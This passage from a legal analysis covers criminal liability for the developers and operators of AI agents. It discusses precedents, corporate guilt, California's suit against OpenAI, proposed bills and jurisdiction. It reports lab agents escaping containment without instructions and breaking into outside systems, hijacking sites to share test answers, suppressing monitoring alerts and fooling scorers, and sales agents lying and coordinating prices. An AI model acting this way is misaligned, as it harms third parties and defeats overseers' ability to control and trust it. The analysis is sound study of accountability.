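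### Samourai Wallet and the Justice Department's policy

Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin app founded by Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill, differed from both Bitcoin Fog and Tornado Cash. Its users kept the keys to their own money, but the company's servers arranged the mixes by combining several people's payments into one transaction. The founders could therefore have stopped the mixing at any time, and it stopped when the authorities seized the servers in April 2024.

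The messages in this case were much worse for the defendants. Rodriguez had described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin", and Hill had recommended Samourai on a darknet forum to someone who wanted to clean "dirty" bitcoin. In July 2025 both pleaded guilty to conspiring to transmit criminal proceeds, under the same statute as in Storm's case, and prosecutors dropped the laundering charge. In November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four.

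Because the founders of Samourai Wallet pleaded guilty, the court did not decide whether a company that never holds its customers' money can be a money transmitter. Staff at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that writes the registration rules, had told prosecutors informally in 2023 that Samourai's not holding customers' money suggested it was not one.

The Justice Department changed its policy while these cases were under way. In April 2025 Todd Blanche, then Deputy Attorney General, told prosecutors to stop pursuing mixers for what their users did. On 21 August Matthew Galeotti, who was running the Criminal Division, said that writing code without ill intent is not a crime (Lee, 2025, *After Roman Storm Trial Motion for Acquittal Still DragonFly SDNY Unsealing Pends*). He added that the department would not approve new charges of the kind Storm was convicted on if the software is truly decentralised,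 only automates transactions between users, and gives nobody else custody and control of the users' money.

The policy still lets prosecutors charge a developer who meant to help criminals, and a later administration can withdraw it. It also applied only to new charges, and on 9 March 2026 the Manhattan prosecutors asked for a date to retry Storm, according to Inner City Press (2026).

### People who sold malware

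Prosecutors have had an easier time with people who sold hacking tools. Taylor Huddleston of Arkansas wrote NanoCore, a program that let its user read another computer's files, record its keystrokes and watch through its webcam. He sold it for about $25 on Hack Forums, a site popular with novice hackers. Prosecutors did not accuse him of breaking into anyone's computer himself. In 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting computer intrusions, and a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison.

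Huddleston had said that NanoCore was for administrators managing computers remotely, and that he had cancelled the licences of customers who discussed hacking. Colton Grubbs of Kentucky made a similar claim about LuminosityLink, which he sold to more than 6,000 people. When he pleaded guilty in 2018, he admitted that he knew some customers were using it on computers without permission and that he had helped them do it.

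Few of these defendants have gone to trial. One who did, Ruslans Bondars, ran Scan4you, a service that checked files against dozens of antivirus programs. VirusTotal, a lawful service, does the same but shares the files with antivirus companies so they can improve their products. Scan4you promised not to share them, which made it useful to people who wanted to test new malware. A Virginia jury convicted Bondars in 2018 of conspiracy and of aiding computer intrusion, and a judge sentenced him to 14 years. As in the Tornado Cash cases, the feature that best showed his intent was a missing control, but Scan4you's promise appealed mainly to criminals, while many people want financial privacy.

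### The evidence prosecutors used

The same five kinds of evidence recur across these cases, and each has a counterpart for the developer of an agent.

| Evidence | Tornado Cash | Samourai Wallet | Malware sellers | Counterpart for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing control | Website, relayer software and token votes, but not the pools | Server that arranged the mixes | Licences, updates or the service itself | Hosting the model, issuing updates, revoking accounts |
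| Income | TORN tokens | Fees on mixes | Sales and subscriptions | Subscriptions, or a share of what the agent steals |
| Knowledge of particular crimes | Chats about thefts; requests from victims | Talk of criminal customers | Customers' questions about hacking | Abuse reports and account reviews |
| Refusal to add controls | No identity checks; a filter that was easy to avoid | No checks on where money came from | Scan4you's promise not to share files | Removing safeguards; ignoring reports |
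| Messages and marketing | Advertised as untraceable | Recommended for "dirty" bitcoin | Advertised on hacking forums | Advertised as willing to commit fraud |

Income alone is the weakest evidence of intent, because honest businesses also make money from their customers. It becomes strong only when the developer earns more if the crime succeeds. Control matters mainly because it lets a developer who learns of a crime stop helping, and whether they stop is evidence of what they want. Messages are usually the most persuasive evidence to a jury. Samourai's founders had put their intent in writing, while prosecutors in Storm's case had to infer his from software updates.

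A lack of controls is ambiguous evidence of intent. Tornado Cash's founders could have refused to build identity checks because they wanted criminal customers or because they believed in privacy, and the Dutch court accepted that they cared about privacy. It still convicted Pertsev because Dutch law does not require a wish to help criminals. An American prosecutor in an accomplice case would have to overcome the privacy explanation.

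### Code as speech

Storm's lawyers also argued that prosecuting him for open-source software violated the First Amendment. The leading case in New York is *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a magazine that published a program for copying encrypted DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that computer code can be speech, because programmers read it and learn from it, but held that the government may regulate what the code does when someone runs it. Failla followed this approach before the trial, finding that the "functional capability of code is not speech", as Baydakova reports. She declined to reopen the question at the April hearing.

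Her distinction is harder to apply to an agent whose developer wrote its instructions in ordinary English. A file that tells an agent how to frighten a hospital into paying a ransom resembles a manual, and American law generally protects people who write manuals. But because the developer gives the file to a model that will carry it out, a court could treat it as functional, like code. The First Amendment also does not protect speech that is integral to a crime, so it would not protect instructions written for a particular customer's extortion scheme.

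### Sugar, morphine and neutral tools

At the April hearing another of Storm's lawyers, Keri Axel, compared him to a merchant who sold sugar to an illegal distillery. She was evidently referring to *United States v. Falcone* (1940), in which the Supreme Court held that people who had sold sugar, yeast and cans to bootleggers were not part of their conspiracy merely because they knew how some buyers would use the goods. In the lower court, Judge Learned Hand had written that a seller must have a stake in the venture's outcome.

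Three years later, in *Direct Sales Co. v. United States*, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a drug wholesaler. The company had supplied a doctor in a small South Carolina town with enough morphine for about 400 doses a day and encouraged large orders with discounts. The justices treated morphine differently from sugar mainly because the law restricted its sale, which gave the company a reason for suspicion that a grocer selling sugar lacks, and because the company had promoted sales far beyond any lawful need.

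Tornado Cash falls between the two. Mixing is lawful, and the Treasury accepts that mixers have legitimate uses, as Klein reminded the judge. But nearly 30% of the ether in the pools came from known crimes, a far higher share than most merchants receive, and the founders knew of specific thefts while they were improving the software.

Recent civil cases have tended to favour suppliers. In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the Supreme Court held that Mexico could not sue gun manufacturers as accomplices just for supplying dealers while knowing that some sold to traffickers. In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), it held that an internet provider was not liable for copyright infringement merely for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing. Prosecutors wrote to Failla that Storm's conduct "bears no resemblance" to Cox's, according to Inner City Press. They have a point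 about the facts, since internet access has many more ordinary uses than a mixer, but the two decisions make it harder to treat continued service as proof of intent.

### A test for the developer of an agent

When someone commits a crime with an agent, four questions help to decide whether its developer is guilty as well:

1. Did the operator commit an offence?
2. Did the developer know about this operator's crime, or only that some customers would probably be criminals?
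3. After learning of it, did the developer do something that helped, and that they could have refused to do?
4. Is there evidence that the developer wanted the crime to succeed, such as a feature with no other use, advice on avoiding the police or a share of the proceeds?

An American accomplice charge is strong if the answers to all four questions favour the prosecution, and its outcome is uncertain if only the first three do. Active participation with full knowledge usually proves the intent that *Rosemond v. United States* requires of an accomplice. But the Supreme Court declined to say in *Rosemond* whether a gun dealer is an accomplice if they sell to a criminal "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use the weapon.

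### Three developers

One developer advertises an agent on a forum for stolen bank cards. It phones pensioners, pretends to be their bank and asks for their security codes. The developer rewrites its script whenever banks change their procedures, charges $200 a month and takes 10% of the proceeds. The developer is an accomplice to wire fraud and probably also a conspirator with the customers, because the 10% is a stake in the crime, which the sugar sellers lacked. A notice saying "for educational use only" would not help. Prosecutors would still need a real customer, because if the only buyer were an undercover officer, there would be no fraud for the developer to have aided. Under English law, section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 makes it a crime to supply an article knowing that it is designed for fraud, even if nobody ever uses it, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison.

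A company might sell a general coding agent to a million customers, 100 of whom are criminals. Any particular customer would then have only a one in 10,000 chance of being a criminal. This is very different from Tornado Cash, and selling the agent would not make the company an accomplice under American law. The chance would probably also be too small to meet the Dutch standard of a considerable chance. In 2005 the Dutch Supreme Court held that the risk of passing on HIV through unprotected sex, which is small but well above one in 10,000 for some acts, was not normally considerable.

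The company's position changes if it learns that a particular customer is committing a crime. Suppose a hospital reports that one account is copying its patient records, the company's abuse team confirms this, and a manager orders the team to leave the account open because it brings in $50,000 a month. From then on, the company is knowingly helping the customer commit the crime. It has less excuse than Tornado Cash's founders had, because it could stop helping by closing the account, while they could not close the pools. If the team merely overlooks the hospital's email, the company is careless but not an accomplice.

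Safeguards that sometimes fail, as Claude's and Codex's did against the novice who breached 14 companies, should not count against this company. A weak safeguard suggests bad intent only if its makers knew it was useless when they introduced it, as Pertsev did with his sanctions filter. Staff emails from the time would be the best evidence of what they knew.

A third developer is a volunteer who publishes a model that anyone can download, charges nothing and keeps no control over it. Months later, the volunteer reads that a gang is using it to write fraudulent emails. Under American law, the volunteer has almost certainly committed no crime, because their only act was to publish the model, and they did not know about the gang when they did so. They can no longer keep the model from the gang, and federal law does not require them to track down the copies.

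The Dutch judgment is less reassuring for the volunteer, since the court held that a developer who wants to be able to act against abuse should build in the means to do so. But Pertsev had a financial interest, kept improving the software until his arrest, and knew that a large share of the money was stolen. Tornado Cash's purpose was also concealment, whereas fraud is only one of many things a general model can do. The appeal court may disagree with the judgment.

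Further releases could put the volunteer at risk. If victims write in and the next version is simply better at languages, the gang's emails will improve, but it is hard to infer that the volunteer intended to help the gang. It is easy to infer that intent if the volunteer trained the new version on transcripts of successful scams.

The risk would arise earlier in England if the model was useful for hacking. Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, to supply a program while believing that it is likely to be used for hacking. A volunteer who strips out a model's safeguards and posts the model on a hacking forum could commit that offence without knowing anyone who downloads it or wanting any attack to succeed.

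## Deciding whether to charge a company whose agent acted without instructions

Companies that build agents also run them, mostly for testing, and in 2026 several of those agents entered other organisations' systems without being told to. The company is easy to identify in such cases and often reports the intrusion itself. The prosecutor's problem is finding a crime that a company can commit without any employee intending to commit one.

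### What the companies disclosed

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic, Meta and Google reported intrusions by their own agents. According to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), outside researchers found that in May OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a site where programmers share code, to pass around test answers. OpenAI had not previously disclosed either incident. The article also lists four intrusions by Anthropic's model Claude, although the company at first reported three.

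At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Josh Hawley named the Commerce and Education Departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Australian government among the targets, 葉 reports. Graham's news site, Nextgov, reported that OpenAI's agents had accessed Census Bureau and SEC data and had tried to hack an Education Department website. The bureau and the SEC both publish a great deal of data, so "accessed" does not establish a break-in, though the attempt on the Education Department looks more like one. LawAI (2026) lists the UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, among the organisations that announced serious containment failures.

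### The dispute over current law

Paul Ohm's suggestion of replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" could support prosecution, but Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he told the same hearing that the need to prove intent could limit hacking laws. He pointed instead to the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive trade practices, and to state tort law.

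Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who would not use the CFAA here, also doubted that rewriting it would help. He told CyberScoop that such laws are supposed to be "technology neutral", so the same rules apply whatever tool the defendant used. That is a reason to avoid a special rule for AI, but Congress could lower the mental state required for crimes involving any software. Reckless operators of self-copying worms and of agents would then face the same liability.

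Elimu Kajunju's argument that a company cannot plead ignorance after several incidents has gained some support from the California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI, which alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This strengthens the evidence that OpenAI knew its agents sometimes escaped, but not that anyone expected a particular agent to enter a particular computer. For example, if 80 incidents occurred in 100,000 test runs, the chance on any one run would be 0.08%. The actual number of runs is not public, and some of the incidents may not have involved anyone else's systems.

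Cohen and colleagues think prosecutors could use the CFAA's lesser damage offence, section 1030(a)(5)(B), which requires only recklessness about the damage. They argue that running a model trained to exploit software, with its safeguards off and a connection to the outside world, could be reckless. They cite the conviction of Robert Morris for his 1988 worm, and *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), in which a judge let car owners sue over a remote software update that caused unintended damage.

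But both defendants meant to reach the computers involved. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's machines, and Porsche sent its update to its customers' cars. A prosecutor would still have to prove that someone at OpenAI intended to access Hugging Face.

The same lawyers advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, along with the risks they considered. These records would protect a company that had been careful. If the law changed, they could also lead to a conviction, because a memo describing a danger that managers then ignored would prove that they knew of it.

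The FBI director, Kash Patel, would exclude these cases because he wants to pursue only people who create models to commit crimes. Tucker quotes him as saying, "We can't be punishing people if they created something lawfully" and a criminal then changed it. Attorney General Todd Blanche's promise to investigate anyone in AI who breaks criminal law could cover these cases, but he made it without explaining how an accident in testing would break the law.

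### How a company becomes guilty

American courts convict companies under *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". A company is guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of their job and at least partly to benefit the company, even if the company had forbidden the conduct. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent at a Portland hotel threatened to stop buying from a supplier who would not pay into a local marketing fund. The Ninth Circuit upheld the company's conviction even though the agent's manager had told him not to do this.

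However, corporate liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees", according to Mondaq, and prosecutors sometimes try to combine what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had not reported a customer's repeated withdrawals of more than $10,000 in cash, each made by using several cheques at once. The First Circuit held that the bank knew everything its employees collectively knew, even if no single employee had all the facts.

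A court could combine one laboratory engineer's knowledge that the test network has a route to the internet with another's that the model searches for passwords. The company would then know of a serious risk. But the First Circuit treated knowledge and wilfulness as separate questions, and combining employees' knowledge does not create an intent that none of them had. Some later courts have refused to combine employees' knowledge at all.

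English law used to be much narrower. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), a shop had advertised a discount on soap powder that was not available, and the House of Lords held that the store manager was too junior for his failings to count as the company's. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 changed this for a list of economic crimes that includes fraud and money laundering but not hacking. A company is guilty if a senior manager commits one of these crimes while acting within their actual or apparent authority. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, extended the rule to all offences. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes the senior manager test as the general English position.

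England also has offences of failing to prevent a crime. Under section 199 of the 2023 Act, in force since September 2025, a large organisation is guilty if a person associated with it, such as an employee or contractor, commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation. It has a defence if it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. Parliament had already created similar offences for bribery and for helping others evade tax.

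Australian and Dutch law focus more on the organisation itself. The Australian Criminal Code lets a prosecutor prove a company's fault by showing that its culture tolerated the offence. In a 2003 case about spreading slurry, the Dutch Supreme Court held that a company can be responsible for conduct within its sphere if it had power over the conduct and accepted it. Failing to take reasonable care can count as acceptance.

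| Rule | What the prosecution needs | Where an uninstructed break-in escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| US, *respondeat superior* | An employee who commits the crime in the course of their work | No employee intended the access |
| England, senior managers | A senior manager who commits the offence | No senior manager intended it either |
| England, failure to prevent fraud | An associated person who commits fraud | Software is not a person, and the offence does not cover hacking |
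| Australia, corporate culture | An employee, officer or authorised representative who does the act | No person in that position did it |
| Netherlands, sphere of the company | Conduct the company accepted, plus the intent the offence requires | It may not, if the company knowingly accepted a considerable chance |

The Dutch rule comes closest to covering the laboratories, although no Dutch court appears to have applied it to a software agent. It is also doubtful that a rate of 0.08% would count as a "considerable chance".

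### Following one break-in to the company

Suppose a laboratory tells an agent to attack a dummy server on its own closed network. The agent finds a way out, logs in to a hospital with a stolen password and copies patient records. An American prosecutor would look for the company's crime as follows:

1. Find a human act. An engineer started the test, and under 18 U.S.C. 2(b) she is responsible for a crime that she willfully causes through the agent.
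2. Look for her intent. She wanted the agent to break into a server that belonged to her employer, with her employer's permission. Had she aimed the agent at one stranger's server and hit another's, her guilty intent would have carried over to the second victim, as it did for Saunders and his poisoned apple. But her intent was lawful, so there is no guilty intent to carry over.
3. Consider everyone else. A security analyst may have seen an odd alert, and a manager may have approved weak containment to save time. Both may have been careless or even reckless, but neither wanted the hospital's records.
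4. Combine them. The company may have known, through several people, that an escape was likely. It still did not intend one.
5. Attribute the crime to the company. The test was part of the employees' work and meant to benefit their employer, so this step would be easy if there were a crime to attribute.

The case against the company fails at step 2, and the later steps cannot change that. A better or worse compliance programme would not have altered the result. Slabe calls such conduct criminal in substance but beyond the reach of the law.

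The result changes if the engineer sees that the agent is inside the hospital's system and lets it continue to find out how far it can get. She then intends the access, and her company is guilty with her. In the OpenAI case, it therefore matters when the company learned of the attack. According to California's complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, days later. OpenAI's published account instead credits a monitoring alert on 19 July. On either account, the company learned of the attack after Hugging Face had shut the agents out on 13 July, so nobody who knew of it chose to let it continue.

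The complaint also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" of earlier escapes. Whether it ignored the signs or missed them makes little difference in a civil suit, but it matters a great deal in a criminal case, because a person can ignore only what they have noticed.

### Agents that deceive customers

The break in the chain would also matter in ordinary commerce. *Who Is the Defendant When an AI Agent Acts Autonomously?* (Nair, 2026) describes May 2026 simulations by New York University's Program on Corporate Compliance and Enforcement. Agents doing commercial jobs, with no instruction to deceive, misrepresented product defects, made up company policies and coordinated their prices.

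Nair concludes from the agents' reasoning text that they were developing an intent of their own. Such text cannot prove that, and an agent's intent has no legal effect unless a person shares it. The summary also gives no figures for how often the agents lied. The experiment is still useful to prosecutors because it gives companies a reason to test their sales agents, and a company that runs such a test will know whether its agents lie.

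If a shop's sales agent tells parents that a recalled cot is safe and nobody at the shop knows, there is no fraud, because the offence requires a person who intends to deceive. Suppose a manager later reads the complaints, checks the transcripts, notices that cot sales have doubled and leaves the agent running. The manager is then knowingly taking money through false statements. This is strong evidence of intent to defraud, and in America the shop is also criminally liable for the manager's crime. Coordinated prices would be harder to prosecute, because criminal price-fixing requires an agreement, and two shops whose agents settle on the same price may not have agreed to anything.

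Customers can sue the seller without proving a crime, so Nair's worry that the victims may have no legal recourse is too pessimistic. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a fare refund. The airline had suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

### What employees do afterwards

A company may commit a crime after an intrusion even if the intrusion was not the company's crime. In 2016 hackers took data on about 57 million people from Uber while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating its security. Joseph Sullivan, the chief security officer, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and had them sign agreements that falsely said they had taken no data. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the commission's investigation and of misprision, which means concealing a known felony.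 The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in 2025.

Misprision, the crime of concealing a felony, requires someone to have committed one, so an executive who hides an agent's intrusion is not guilty of it if no human had the intent that hacking requires. Obstruction does not require an earlier crime, so an executive who deletes the agent's logs or lies to federal investigators can go to prison even if the intrusion could never have led to a charge. The prosecutor's best case against a laboratory may well concern what its staff did after an escape.

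Statements made before an escape can also matter. An executive who tells customers that tests run in a sealed environment, knowing this is false, in order to win their business commits ordinary fraud. Prosecutors would have to prove what that executive knew, and general evidence about the company's culture would not be enough.

### California's suit

Any alternative to a hacking charge may punish people who did nothing blameworthy or encourage companies to keep quiet about their agents' misconduct.

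California chose a civil suit. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). The complaint of 16 November accuses the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC of breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law by running dangerous tests without proper oversight and misleading the public about safeguards. It also alleges that their practices are a public nuisance, and that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with little more than public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

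Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state wants a court order changing how OpenAI works, the return of money that people lost, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each responsible defendant. Bonta also wants the company to give up profits from the risky practices. The total penalty depends on how the court counts violations. If each of 80 losses of control is one violation, the maximum is $200,000 per defendant. In a 1973 case against door-to-door encyclopedia sellers, however, the California Supreme Court counted one violation for each person who heard the false claims. If a court counted this way and found that OpenAI had misled a million users, the maximum would be $2.5 billion per defendant, although judges can impose much less.

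OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major laboratory has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to stronger safeguards. *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) quotes a 22 November newsletter in which Bonta wrote that OpenAI "disregarded red flags". As of early December, no ruling in the case appears to be public.

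The objection about fault has limited force here. The Unfair Competition Law does not require intent, and losing such a case brings no criminal conviction or prison sentence. The nuisance claim may require proof that OpenAI knew of the danger, since a California appeals court held in 2017 that lead paint manufacturers were liable for promoting the paint only if they actually knew it was dangerous. To show knowledge, California can point to OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which the state says go back nearly a decade.

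A more serious objection is that legal action may discourage companies from disclosing safety problems. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, notes that the complaint uses two of OpenAI's publications. One reported that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts, and the other found that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A rival company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that their client should publish less. Transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois would seldom prevent this, because they require developers to report only extreme incidents, such as those causing more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage.

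However, OpenAI kept quiet about the German wiki and RubyGems before any state had sued it over its agents, so fear of lawsuits cannot be the only reason companies stay silent. A company that expects no consequences also has little reason to speak up.

### The bills in Congress

Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the CFAA to cover operators and developers under different tests. Accounts of the operator test vary. According to 葉, the operator must know that the agent will recklessly cause hacking damage, which would be hard to prove. Roll Call reports that Hawley wanted users to be liable for "reckless deployment". The second version would cover a broker who watched an agent guess passwords and ran it again unchanged.

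Hawley spoke of reckless design by developers, but 葉 reports a "should have known" test, which is easier for prosecutors to meet. By late 2026 every maker of a capable coding agent knows that its agent can hack, so in practice the case would depend on whether the maker's precautions were reasonable. A laboratory that tests its own agent is both operator and developer, and prosecutors would naturally choose the developer test.

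Murphy said that executives could face prison. American law rarely imprisons people for carelessness, but it sometimes does. In *United States v. Hanousek* (1999), the Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction of a railway supervisor in Alaska after a worker's digger pierced an oil pipeline beside a river. The Clean Water Act punishes negligent pollution with up to a year in prison, and the court held that ordinary negligence was enough. A similar limit on sentences would answer much of the objection about fault, which would remain if the CFAA's existing maximum sentences applied to a developer who merely should have known better.

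The bill gives a company a reason not to report an escape, because the report gives prosecutors evidence for the next case. But "should have known" also covers what competitors have published, so a company gains less by hiding its own incidents. Congress could strengthen the incentive to report by borrowing from a policy that the Justice Department's Criminal Division revised in May 2025. The division will normally decline to prosecute a company that reports its own misconduct promptly, cooperates and repairs the damage, if there are no aggravating circumstances. The company has to report before there is an outside threat of exposure, which could be a problem when the victim notices first, as Hugging Face did.

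The Stop Rogue AI Act, from the House members Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, avoids both objections because it punishes nobody. According to Lawler's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026), it would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, including tamper-proof logs and an inventory of every agent an organisation runs. The standards would be voluntary for most companies, though the bill would push federal contractors to meet them. If another law punished carelessness, a prosecutor could still use the standards to show a jury what careful companies do.

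Lori Trahan's House bill, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). It is uncertain whether any of these bills will pass. Most Republicans on Hawley's subcommittee were more worried about falling behind China. The day before the hearing, AI executives signed safety commitments at the White House that President Trump called "morally binding", but a prosecutor cannot charge anyone with breaking them.

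### Strict liability and software as an employee

LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm asked Congress to impose strict liability on developers and deployers when an AI-related cyber incident causes serious physical injury or death. He also suggested letting victims of an agent's cyberattack sue under the CFAA. The statute already allows civil suits, but only over a violation, which requires the same human intent as a prosecution. The change would remove that requirement for victims.

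Strict liability makes the most sense for compensation. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for it by comparing the development of the most advanced AI to keeping wild animals. When a hospital's systems fail, someone has to bear the loss, and the patients have a stronger claim to be spared than the laboratory that ran the test.

A criminal conviction is also a statement of blame, and American courts have mostly confined strict criminal liability to minor regulatory offences. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, although he had not caused the problem. He was fined $250. Even under *Park*, an officer who had been powerless to prevent the violation would have had a defence.

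Mihailis Diamantis, another legal scholar, proposes that courts treat an AI as a company's employee if the company controls it and benefits from it. This would supply the employee through whom a company is normally held guilty. Critics can fairly object that a laboratory with excellent safeguards would be as guilty as one with none, but *Hilton Hotels* already allows that result when a human employee disobeys instructions. Proving a guilty mind is the larger difficulty. Diamantis would infer it from patterns of harmful conduct, but Slabe doubts that prosecutors could often prove a pattern. The inference would also depend on how many incidents were known, so a company that concealed earlier incidents would look innocent when a later one was discovered.

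### Looking at the agent's own behaviour

Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, propose that courts use an agent's behaviour as evidence about the people behind it, without making the agent a legal person. Courts would treat the agent's pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for the care its makers took. They would then use a diagram of causes and effects to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users.

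In one example, a user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a huge scale. No human ordered the copying. The agent's safety features would still be relevant to the charging decision, because a person decided whether the agent needed permission before creating others.

The first characteristic is dangerous in a criminal trial. OpenAI's agents persistently pursued Hugging Face's credentials, which is evidence of the agents' goal but almost no evidence of what any employee wanted. If a court treated the agent's goal as the company's intent, it would convict the company without proof of fault. The framework would be fairer if it were used only to show what people chose and could have foreseen, and it suits the civil claims that make up most of its case studies. It could also discourage companies from keeping detailed logs,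 because the logs would provide more evidence against them.

In *'Hard AI Crime'* (2024), Elina Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor consider cases where neither the software nor any human deserves punishment, such as a trading program that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts. They propose a system of deterrence outside criminal law, since a program that weighs costs and benefits can treat a penalty as a cost even though it cannot feel blame.

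In economic theory, an offence is no longer worth committing when the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection exceeds the gain. If cheating would earn an agent 50 points and monitors catch 5% of cheats, the penalty has to exceed 50 / 0.05 = 1,000 points. If the agent learns to hide and monitors catch only 0.5%, the threshold rises to 10,000.

The proposal answers the objection about fault because it punishes no human. It works less well for today's agents, which do not reliably calculate in this way. The agents in the July intrusion also put much effort into fooling the scorer. Their developer would still have to set the penalties and do the monitoring, so the proposal cannot replace a rule that gives the developer a reason to do both.

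### An offence of failing to prevent harm

Slabe proposes adapting England's failure-to-prevent offences. The prosecution would have to prove that an AI system caused harm above a threshold set by statute, and that the company had developed and deployed it. Internal use, including tests, would count as deployment. The prosecution would not have to prove that the agent or any employee had a guilty mind. The company would avoid conviction if it proved that it had taken reasonable precautions.

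Allowing a laboratory to defend itself by proving it took care answers the objection about fault better than strict liability does. American courts could probably accept placing that burden on the defendant. In *Patterson v. New York* (1977), the Supreme Court let a state require a murder defendant to prove extreme emotional disturbance, because this did not contradict any element the prosecution had to prove. Shifting the burden also makes practical sense, because the laboratory has the test records and a prosecutor starts with almost none.

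The threshold needs more thought. If it resembles the $1 billion in the state reporting laws, it would exclude the intrusion at Hugging Face and every other intrusion the laboratories disclosed in 2026. A lower threshold based on the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in would cover them, and the CFAA already uses $5,000 in losses for some purposes. The maximum penalty could then rise with the harm.

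An English case suggests that the statute itself needs to protect companies that report their own wrongdoing. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, discovered in 2014 that a manager had paid bribes to win contracts. It dismissed those involved and reported the bribes to the authorities. Prosecutors still charged it with failing to prevent bribery, and in 2018 a jury rejected its defence that its procedures had been adequate. By then the company had no money or business, so the judge imposed no penalty.

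That result could discourage laboratories from reporting intrusions. Congress could reduce this effect by limiting a company to a civil penalty for an incident if it reports the intrusion to the victim and the government within, say, 72 hours of discovering it. A company that knew of an intrusion and did not report it would lose this protection, and its silence would be admissible as evidence of whether its precautions had been reasonable. Such a rule would have given OpenAI a reason to report the RubyGems incident before outside researchers found it, if its staff knew of it at the time.

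## Finding a court with jurisdiction and getting evidence and suspects from abroad

Suppose a man in Spain tells an agent to steal patient records from a hospital in Australia. The agent runs on a server he rents in Germany and uses a model that an American company makes and runs in the United States. All four countries have part of the evidence and some claim to the case, but only the Spanish police can arrest him.

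### Which countries can try the operator

A state can normally try a crime if part of it took place on its territory, including the defendant's actions and, in most countries, the resulting harm. Many states also try their own citizens for crimes committed abroad, and a few claim jurisdiction because the victim was a citizen.

Article 22 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 cybercrime treaty that about 80 states have joined, requires each party to be able to try hacking and computer fraud committed on its territory. Unless it has opted out, a party must also be able to try its own nationals for committing such offences abroad if the conduct was a crime there too. The treaty's explanatory report says that a state should claim jurisdiction when the attacked computer is on its territory, even if the attacker is elsewhere.

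| Country | Link to the theft | Claim to try the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Spain | He gave the order there | Strong, and stronger if he is a Spanish citizen |
| Australia | The hospital's computers are there | Strong |
| Germany | The agent ran there | Arguable, since the treaty does not settle whether a rented server is enough |
| United States | The model chose each step there | Arguable under the CFAA and the wire fraud statute |

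British law is stricter about basing jurisdiction on an intermediate server. The UK's Computer Misuse Act requires a significant link with the country, such as the defendant or the target computer having been there. If the man had rented his server in London, that alone would probably not give an English court jurisdiction.

Since 2001, the CFAA's definition of a protected computer has expressly included computers abroad whose use affects American commerce or communications. An Australian hospital's server arguably qualifies once someone attacks it through American machines. In the first important case, Aleksey Ivanov broke into a Connecticut company's computers from Russia and demanded money. A federal judge ruled in 2001 that American law applied to him, because the harm occurred in Connecticut and because Congress had meant the statutes he was charged under to apply abroad.

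The wire fraud statute does not mention foreign conduct, and American courts presume that Congress legislates only for the United States unless it clearly indicates otherwise. In *United States v. Napout* (2020), a case about bribes in international football, the Second Circuit asked whether the use of American wires was a core component of the scheme or only incidental. An email that happens to pass through a server in Virginia uses American wires only incidentally, but using a model there to write all of an agent's false statements looks much more like a core component. On that reasoning, American courts could try frauds with no American victim or defendant because the operator used a model hosted in the United States. Prosecutors would seldom want such a case, but they might if the operator's own country refused to act.

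The American claim to jurisdiction depends on where the model runs, not on who made it. If the man had downloaded the model and run it on the German server, no part of the theft would have taken place in the United States.

### Finding the right American district

The US Constitution requires a crime to be tried in a district where part of it took place, a rule known as venue. Prosecutors only have to show that venue is more likely than not to be proper, but they can lose a conviction if they choose the wrong district.

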